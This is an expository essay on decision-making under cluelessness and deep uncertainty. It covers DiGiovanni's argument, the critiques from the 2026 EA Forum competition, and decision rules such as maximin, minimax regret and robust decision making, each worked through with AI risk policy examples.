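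The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored give Lewis some support. Forecasters' ability to tell which borders would change declined gradually over longer horizons and was still well above chance at 25 years. But someone who correctly forecasts that a country will break up hasn't forecast whether the breakup will make the world better, even over the next century.

Someone with precise credences can accept all of DiGiovanni's doubts and still decide whether to act. Suppose they think their judgments are equally likely to be right 60% of the time or, because of bias, only 45% of the time. The average is 52.5%, which is above the 50% needed to justify acting if the stakes are equal. DiGiovanni would call the equal probabilities arbitrary. He and this person could therefore agree on the whole forecasting record and still disagree about whether to act on it.

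Lewis also argues, on practical grounds, that people decide better when they commit to precise numbers. DiGiovanni replies that "better" means better on average over some set of decisions, and that choosing the set already assumes the kind of precise weights in dispute. This reply is fair for total consequences, which nobody can measure, but weaker for ordinary forecasts, where people can compare results with and without precise numbers.

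DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods across fields where discoveries overturn earlier thinking at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as surprises become more common. This wouldn't test forecasts about the far future, but it could show how quickly forecasting skill declines as forecasters miss more of the relevant possibilities.

### Everyday decisions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions share the problem. People choose jobs and run companies without precise models or having thought of everything that could happen, yet nobody calls them clueless. Greaves herself notes that choices meeting her three conditions are everywhere.

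DiGiovanni answers that coarse understanding matters only when the choice depends on how the missing details are filled in. In everyday life it usually doesn't, because people understand the main causes well and have succeeded in similar situations many times. People who try to improve the whole future have neither advantage, and they have found many considerations that reversed earlier conclusions.

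Ben West, who has long been involved in effective altruism, questions that history. He notes that Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology in 2011, and that someone told him in 2015 that one AI safety group was doing harm for this reason. People who publicized AI risk may therefore have misjudged a danger they knew about, rather than been unaware of it. West also finds that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni replies that knowing about a danger only in outline is a form of unawareness.

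West's observation is some evidence that few surprises remain, at least of the kinds this community looks for. Ten years is a short time, though. Another participant points to the alchemists who made gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares these worries to radical skepticism, the view that we can't know that the external world exists. People who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a skeptic's satisfaction would have almost none left. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who demands proof, but DiGiovanni demands only a non-arbitrary reason to expect one action to be better, a standard everyday choices can meet.

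His conclusion also covers the decision to learn more. With precise credences, free information never makes a choice worse in expectation. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* notes that people with imprecise credences may sometimes have to pay to avoid free information, and that new evidence can widen their range of probabilities. DiGiovanni adds that studying a problem can lead someone to attempt a project worse than what they would otherwise have done. The commenter grants that this can happen but sees no reason why it would undermine learning in general. If it did, impartial altruists would have no more justification for seeking a way out of cluelessness than for resting.

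### Money pumps and better-informed selves

Two further objections are meant to show that treating options as incomparable is irrational. The first is that a person who does so can lose money for nothing. Suppose a donor plans to give $10,000 to AI control research and finds this incomparable with giving $10,000 to malaria nets. She has no reason to refuse if asked to switch to the nets. Giving $9,900 to AI control is also incomparable with the nets, so she has no reason to refuse if then asked to switch to that. She ends up with a plan she considers worse than her original one.

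This argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. A donor who remembers her first plan can refuse the second switch. DiGiovanni thinks the assumption is much less plausible than his own normative premise. He also notes that a money pump gives people a motive to rank their options but doesn't show which option has better consequences.

The other objection, which goes back to the philosopher Caspar Hare, concerns deference to a better-informed version of oneself. A donor must choose between two sealed envelopes. A coin toss has decided which one will fund AI control and which will fund malaria nets, and someone then adds a dollar to the left one. The left envelope offers the same chances plus a dollar, so it seems better. But the donor knows that once she sees the contents she will have no preference, whichever way the coin fell, because a dollar is too little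 to settle the comparison. Her preference for the left envelope therefore conflicts with the view she knows she would hold with more information.

That conflict can't arise for someone who ranks every pair of options. DiGiovanni again replies that a rule about consistency is no evidence about which cause does more good. This is true, but people who accept incomparability still have to give up a natural principle about learning from their better-informed selves.

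### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an entry that solved the problem or advanced the debate. Entrants submitted 76 essays, and EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists those the site published in August. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who had worked with DiGiovanni on the subject. They saw promise in the winning essays but didn't award the large prize, and said they hadn't changed their minds significantly. All three had helped develop the arguments being criticized, so their verdict is only weak evidence of whether the critiques succeed.

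The first-prize essay, by Elliott Thornley, relies on a weakness of the maximality rule that Mogensen had acknowledged. The rule can permit an option that isn't best on any admissible probability function. Suppose you have no idea how likely some claim is, so your set includes probabilities from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 if it is false, or save one person for certain. The rule permits saving the one person, even though at every probability at least one of the other options has a higher expected number of lives saved.

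| Lives saved in expectation | Claim 0.5% likely | Claim 50% likely | Claim 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| 100 if false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| One for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Saving one person is not the best option under any probability function, but for each bet there is some function under which saving one person is better. The maximality rule therefore permits saving one person if the bets are the only alternatives. Choosing between the bets by coin toss, however, saves 50 people in expectation whatever the probability, so it is better than saving one under every function. Under mild conditions, any option that is not best under any function is likewise worse, under every function, than some random choice among the other options. If such options exist, DiGiovanni's conclusion that no action is ever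 justifiably preferable is false.

Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one probability function. People could find one by asking which probabilities they would give if forced to name a number, and then maximizing expected value. This is close to acting on a best guess.

Clifton finds the argument thought-provoking but doubts that it offers much guidance. An option could be best on one function and terrible on another. For example, one function might favor working for a responsible AI company, while another favors leaving to campaign for a pause. He also doubts that people can tell which options are best on some function. And a person who preferred tossing the coin no longer prefers the chosen bet to saving one person once the coin lands, much as the donor loses her preference when she opens the envelopes.

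One of the two second-prize essays, Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule gives a single dissenting function a veto. If an action's expected value ran from −0.001 to +1,000,000, the rule would still give no reason to take it. A tiny piece of evidence that raised the bottom of the range above zero would then create a full preference. Vinding proposes that preference should come in degrees. For a range that includes zero, one simple measure is

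(lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The program with a range of −2 to +5 scores 3/7, or about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a moderate reason to choose it.

Clifton objects that ranking two options by the midpoints of their ranges can give a different result when the same background consequence is added to both. Vinding's reply includes an example of this with four probability functions.

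| Option | Expected value on each function | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The same background moves the ends of the two ranges differently, so A is ahead without it and B is ahead with it. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, and that other graded measures may avoid it. DiGiovanni's objection matters more in practice. He sees no reason to think that the best case is further from zero than the worst case. If the bottom of its range could as easily be −6 as −2, the program's score could be −0.09 instead of 0.43. A graded rule reduces the veto problem, but its user still has to know roughly where the range ends.

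### Setting aside what nobody can judge

The other second-prize essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), develops bracketing, a proposal by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé to base choices only on consequences that people aren't clueless about. This sounds like common sense, since it could let a donor choose the malaria charity for the children it saves. The difficulty is deciding how to divide up the consequences. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* divides them by person. It sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on the rest.

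The next table shows a case where this has a startling result. Nobody has any idea how likely event E is, and the numbers are each person's welfare.

| Person | A, if E | A, if not E | B, if E | B, if not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

A is certainly better for the first person. For each of the others, the better option depends on the probability of E, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them out and favors A. But B certainly produces more total welfare. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which compares options by the largest groups of people whose combined welfare can be compared. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the top-down version favors B.

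*Impartial Partially* defends choosing A because only the first person has a definite complaint about either choice. Mogensen replies that this depends on how we identify people. If we give the name "Twiggy" to whoever would have welfare 20 under B, then A is certainly worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni likes the essay's method but doubts that it would guide many real choices. A donation to the malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we may be as clueless about the balance between them as we were about the total.

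### What cluelessness leaves standing

Even if DiGiovanni is right, his conclusion applies only to reasons that come from impartial concern for all consequences. People can still have other reasons to keep promises, tell the truth and show compassion. He argues that when one moral view can't rank two options, the choice can rest on the views that do. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* doubts that other moral views avoid the problem so easily. This is a legitimate worry for rules justified by their long-run effects, but someone who keeps a promise because they made it doesn't need to forecast the consequences.

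Cluelessness about the far future also doesn't undermine concern for people now alive, because forecasts about them need only cover their lifetimes. We can know that being killed by AI would be bad for them without comparing possible far-future civilizations. A government can therefore justify a program to protect its own citizens without taking any view about the next million years.

That removes the first of the three doubts in DiGiovanni's model, about which future is better, but leaves the other two. In the model, control research could change the chance of rogue AI by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. If rogue AI would kill everyone and a life is worth $10 million, the research is worth between −$100,000 and +$200,000 to each person now alive, before counting its cost or side effects. The maximality rule still gives no preference, but evidence could narrow this range within a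 few years. Developers can test whether control methods catch AI systems that misbehave, and outsiders can watch whether companies that adopt them become less careful.

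## Choosing without agreed probabilities

A government that must decide before that evidence arrives can't use the maximality rule to choose. Economists, statisticians and engineers have developed other rules for people who can list the possible outcomes but can't say, or can't agree, how likely each one is.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's point that a political scientist could put a probability on Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure.

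Some economists deny that people ever face uncertainty without probabilities. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability, because their choices imply one. The law professor Cass Sunstein replies that his two Labrador retrievers' choices also imply probabilities, about cars and strangers for example, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. His reply shows that an implied probability may have no evidence behind it, but not that a government would choose better without one.

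Sunstein accepts that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can often put the probability within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and a break-even calculation may then be enough to decide. It isn't enough when the range includes the action threshold, as it does for the $100 program that removes 0.1% of the risk from AI.

AI is also a harder case than Knight's because nobody can list all the outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. The harms AI could do have not all been identified in this way. The term "deep uncertainty" covers this ignorance of outcomes, Knight's ignorance of probabilities, and disputes about which model of the world to use.

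### Belief and Plausibility

One response is to report ignorance separately from chance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains how with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen sides have stars.

You have seen three of the six sides and one has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of a star. Belief, Lohn's term for how far the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because you know of only one star among the six sides. Plausibility is 4/6 because you have ruled out only two sides, so the other four could have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

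For AI, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything except N. The probability leaves ignorance out:

probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of mind can therefore produce the same probability. Lohn gives two readings of the concerned group's initial 25% estimate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

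| Reading of "25%" | Certain it will happen (Belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert knows the odds | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| The expert knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could show where people disagree. Nobody asked the skeptics and the concerned group these two questions, so in principle both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only over how much evidence there was against it. Lohn thinks the reasons they gave make this unlikely.

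The brief doesn't explain how to act on the answers. Suppose a program is worth funding if the risk is above 5%. If an expert who knows the odds puts the risk at 25%, there is a clear reason to fund it. If the expert knows almost nothing, Belief is far below 5% and Plausibility is far above it. A government that acted on Plausibility would have to protect itself against anything it knew nothing about, because complete ignorance gives every danger a Plausibility of 100%. If it acted on Belief instead, it would ignore a new danger until somebody had strong evidence of it.

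Combining experts' judgments is also a problem for this approach, which is better suited to describing what people know than to deciding what to do. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. Dempster's rule spreads the conflict over the other categories in proportion and gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to get from experts as probabilities are.

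### Three rules and a regret table

Other methods start from the possible losses. Suppose a government is choosing between no action, preparation (such as testing and emergency plans) and strict limits on AI development. For each option, it estimates the total loss in three scenarios, including the cost of the response.

| Response | Benign | Moderate | Severe | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
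| No action | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Preparation | 2 | 8 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government that follows this rule adopts strict limits, because the worst possible loss under them is 20, which is smaller than under any alternative.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more an option loses in a scenario than the best option for that scenario would have lost. In the benign scenario, the best option is no action, which loses nothing, so the regret from strict limits is 15. In the severe scenario, the best option is strict limits, which lose 20, so the regret from preparation is 60 − 20 = 40. The choice is again strict limits, with a maximum regret of 15, compared with 40 for preparation and 80 for no action.

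Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that is good enough. If the government will accept losses up to 20, only strict limits are acceptable in all three scenarios. If it will accept losses only up to 10, strict limits are acceptable in none of them, and preparation is acceptable in two.

In another scenario, the limits backfire, perhaps because research moves to a less careful country. Taking no action then loses 0, preparation loses 2 and strict limits lose 60.

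| Response | Regret: benign | Moderate | Severe | Limits backfire | Maximum, first three scenarios | Maximum, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 12 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Preparation | 2 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 15 | 60 |

The government now chooses preparation under minimax regret. Maximin no longer selects a single response, since preparation and strict limits both have a largest loss of 60. If the government accepts losses up to 20, each of the three responses is acceptable in three of the four scenarios.

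The government didn't have to estimate how likely the limits were to backfire. Once it listed that scenario, a one-in-a-million chance would have changed its choice as much as an even chance. Removing the severe scenario would also have led it to choose preparation. These rules replace judgments about probability with judgments about which scenarios to include.

Those judgments are hard to make without some idea of probability. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of maximin, would consider only "realistic" threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already given it a rough probability. In the example, somebody has to decide whether the backfiring scenario is realistic, and supporters of strict limits are likely to disagree with opponents about that.

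### Where the scenarios come from

Governments have chosen planning scenarios badly before. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used for national planning were about terrorism, which skewed its list of what the country needed. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19.

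For AI, Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They do this for four kinds of crisis: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and concentration of power. This makes it harder for one person's main worry to fill the list. But the list doesn't distinguish likely combinations from unlikely ones, and it still depends on which features someone chose.

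Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned about scenarios that nobody thinks of, because people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. They base their proposal on an exercise the US government already requires of insurers. In 2024, each insurer had to estimate its losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, hour and wind speed specified. They propose that one group write AI scenarios in similar detail, and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. This method still uses probabilities, but only after the scenarios are written. It could reduce worry as well as increase it, since a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

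### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle assigns the burden of proof when a danger is uncertain. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes its strongest form, in which people who create a possible risk must show that it is acceptable, and governments must regulate even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein rejects this version, arguing in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a government that tried to avoid all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. In the four-scenario example, the principle would forbid doing nothing because AI might be dangerous, and forbid strict limits because they might backfire.

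Sunstein has more sympathy for a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but won't bring benefits until much later. Both are reasons to correct for known mistakes, even when the probabilities are clear.

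Gardiner defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for some choices without reliable probabilities. If one option yields either $100 or a bullet, another yields either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and the odds are unknown, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the bullet. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when, in addition to lacking reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the safer option gives up and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly.

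AI does not seem to meet the condition that little is given up. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. For someone who agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence could extend life expectancy to 1,400 years, doing so would mean giving up much more than $50.

Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people with an unlimited dislike of risk. Sunstein thinks this is mistaken when the probabilities are completely unknown, because the objection assumes that people have probabilities in mind. The objection is stronger when the probabilities are known to fall within a range. If officials know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule still requires them to eliminate that risk at almost any price.

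In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but in 2024 he defends it for a narrow set of cases. It makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require an extreme sacrifice. Officials can often judge whether these conditions hold without probabilities, but they need to know roughly how large the gains and losses are. In the three-scenario table, strict limits cut the largest loss from 60 to 20 and lose 13 more than preparation if AI turns out to be benign, which fits his conditions fairly well. If the limits lost 55 in the benign scenario, maximin would still favor them because 55 is less than 60, but they would no longer meet Sunstein's conditions, since the government would be giving up 53 to lower its largest loss by 5.

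Maximin also works badly when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and some very bad but not catastrophic hazards, a few of which have a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, the society could spend everything on one of the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely.

He nevertheless concludes that strong protection is reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. For AI, this conclusion goes beyond his own conditions, because he expects society to lose a great deal by eliminating AI's worst cases. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, is more cautious about abandoning ordinary methods. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he grants that unknown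 probabilities make expected value harder to use, but says that without cost-benefit analysis we would give up a disciplined way to weigh the loss.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a more practical method around the year 2000. In robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, summarize, a computer model serves to test plans instead of predicting what will happen. The work goes in a loop:

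1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs the model for each option in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. Decision-makers compare the trade-offs and suggest new or improved options.
5. Analysts search for further futures in which the favored option fails, and repeat the process if they find any.

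*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method. David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. They used ranges for uncertain assumptions, such as how much energy prices affect economic growth. A search program picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the many more that were possible. The researchers then varied the five most important assumptions and calculated each policy's regret in every future. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology offered large returns to scale or people learned about it by using it.

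Robalino and Lempert then found that the combined policy was preferable if people gave at least a moderate probability both to high climate damage and to an economy that behaves in these ways. Officials could use that result without agreeing on exact probabilities, much as they can use an action threshold.

Supporters of the method usually recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask how anyone can say that one range is wider than another without using probabilities. In the four-scenario example, if losses up to 20 are acceptable, the three responses tie at three scenarios each. But if an analyst splits the severe scenario into an engineered pandemic and a loss of control, with the same losses in each, strict limits are acceptable in four scenarios out of five and the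 other responses in only three. If the analyst splits the backfiring scenario instead, strict limits come last. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, which works like giving each an equal probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. Instead of counting futures, analysts can count the probability functions that give a policy an acceptable expected value. If the evidence doesn't single out one function as correct, the weight on a function isn't the probability that it is correct. They admit that some readers will suspect the weights are probabilities anyway. Analysts who count futures can't give this answer, because exactly one future will happen.

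They also object to measuring success by regret, as the method's supporters usually do, because an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. In the next table, minimax regret favors preparation over limits only when the list leaves out a total ban.

| Response | Loss, mild scenario | Loss, severe scenario | Maximum regret without the ban | Maximum regret with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
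| Preparation | 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Limits | 25 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Total ban | 60 | 5 | Not considered | 50 |

The ban has the largest regret of the three options, yet proposing it changes the choice from preparation to limits. An advocate of limits could therefore propose a ban just to get limits chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad would instead set a level of acceptable loss that doesn't depend on the alternatives. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though every option then has a regret of zero. This doesn't distort the choice between options, but it makes low regret a poor sign that a plan is safe.

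They conclude that robust satisficing deserves more study, but they don't claim it is the right rule. Lempert and his colleagues have written that tests are needed to show whether their method improves decisions. Existing studies have examined how people use the tools and what they think of them, because the long-run results of the decisions aren't known yet. The method therefore has no long-run track record either, so people who distrust long-range forecasts for lacking one can't prefer this method on the basis of its record.

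### Policies that suit many futures

Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AI forecasts as scenarios to plan for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They sort policies by how much each depends on when powerful AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. They advise governments to prioritize the policies that don't depend on timing and to state openly what timing the others assume.

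This is good advice for measures that need few resources, and it lets people with very different forecasts start work together. But it is less neutral than it sounds. For security against dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too early. The recommendation depends on that judgment about relative losses and on which timelines count as plausible.

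Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk probabilities are too unreliable for policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk, along with policies that reduce uncertainty. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the institute, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint and fails if one capable model leaks. With resilience, hospitals that have spare protective equipment and companies that have secure software are better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

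Resilience also appeals to people with other aims. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and treats resilience as part of how a country competes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. It requires ordinary policymaking to work better across all of society, and a rule for a few AI companies is easier to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

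### When the worst case needs more

A policy that works reasonably well in every scenario may be too weak for the worst one. In the four-scenario example, preparation has the smallest maximum regret, but it leads to a loss of 60 if the danger is severe, three times the loss under strict limits. If a loss of 60 meant extinction, recovery would be impossible, and low regret in the other scenarios would do little to make up for it.

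In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues ranked 13 kinds of emergency response under several decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilizing institutions and joint international action close to the top. The order changed when they counted only responses that would decisively stop a crisis. Mobilizing institutions then qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first, at 32%. The responses that only existential scenarios required were all forms of containment. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 responses had no substitute, so a government that had prepared the 11 most widely useful ones could still fail. The study has too few ratings to support the exact ranking, but any list that ranks measures by how many scenarios they help in can place a measure low even when some scenarios require it.

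Narayanan and Kapoor answer that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. This is the backfiring scenario in the regret table. But they say they describe what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on others. A policy designed for the median outcome can be badly wrong for a severe one that has a 10% chance.

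Robust decision making also allows analysts to devise a better option. Suppose the government prepares strict limits in advance but imposes them only after a warning. The extra preparation adds a loss of 2, so this plan loses 4 in the benign scenario, 10 in the moderate one and 4 in the one where limits would backfire. In the severe scenario, the plan loses 35 if a warning comes. Its maximum regret is then 15, far below the 40 for preparation alone.

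Like any capability trigger, the plan depends on the warning. In an added scenario where the danger is severe and no warning comes, the plan loses 62, preparation alone loses 60, and strict limits lose 20. The plan's maximum regret rises to 42, and minimax regret again selects preparation alone. Yet the plan is only 2 worse than preparation alone without a warning and 25 better with one. Considering just these two scenarios, anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance of a warning should prefer the plan, but minimax regret does not use probabilities.

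### How much accuracy these methods save

A government doesn't need probabilities if one response is best or nearly best in every scenario. Much of what Sarma and colleagues recommend may be cheap enough to meet this condition. When the ranking of responses changes from one scenario to another, the rules in this section still produce a choice, but without using any evidence about which scenario is more likely.

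Even rough evidence about probabilities is worth using, because it can change which policy is best. In the four-scenario example, minimax regret favors preparation. But suppose the government is confident only that the severe scenario has at least a 30% chance and that limits have at most a 5% chance of backfiring. Strict limits then have the lowest expected loss, however the remaining probability is split between the benign and moderate scenarios. If the severe scenario has only a 10% chance, strict limits never have the lowest expected loss. The government therefore has to tell a 10% chance from a 30% chance. This is much easier than telling 20% from 21%, although people who study AI risk don't yet agree on which of the two is closer to the truth.

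All of these methods still need the losses in the table, each of which is an effect forecast. Someone has to predict how much harm strict limits would prevent in a severe scenario and how much they would do if they backfired. The figures can be rough. Under minimax regret, preparation beats strict limits in the four-scenario table whenever backfiring limits would lose more than 40, so the choice is the same whether the true loss is 45 or 90. But if the true loss is 30, the government should adopt the limits, and a better forecast of the hazard wouldn't show that it had overestimated the loss.
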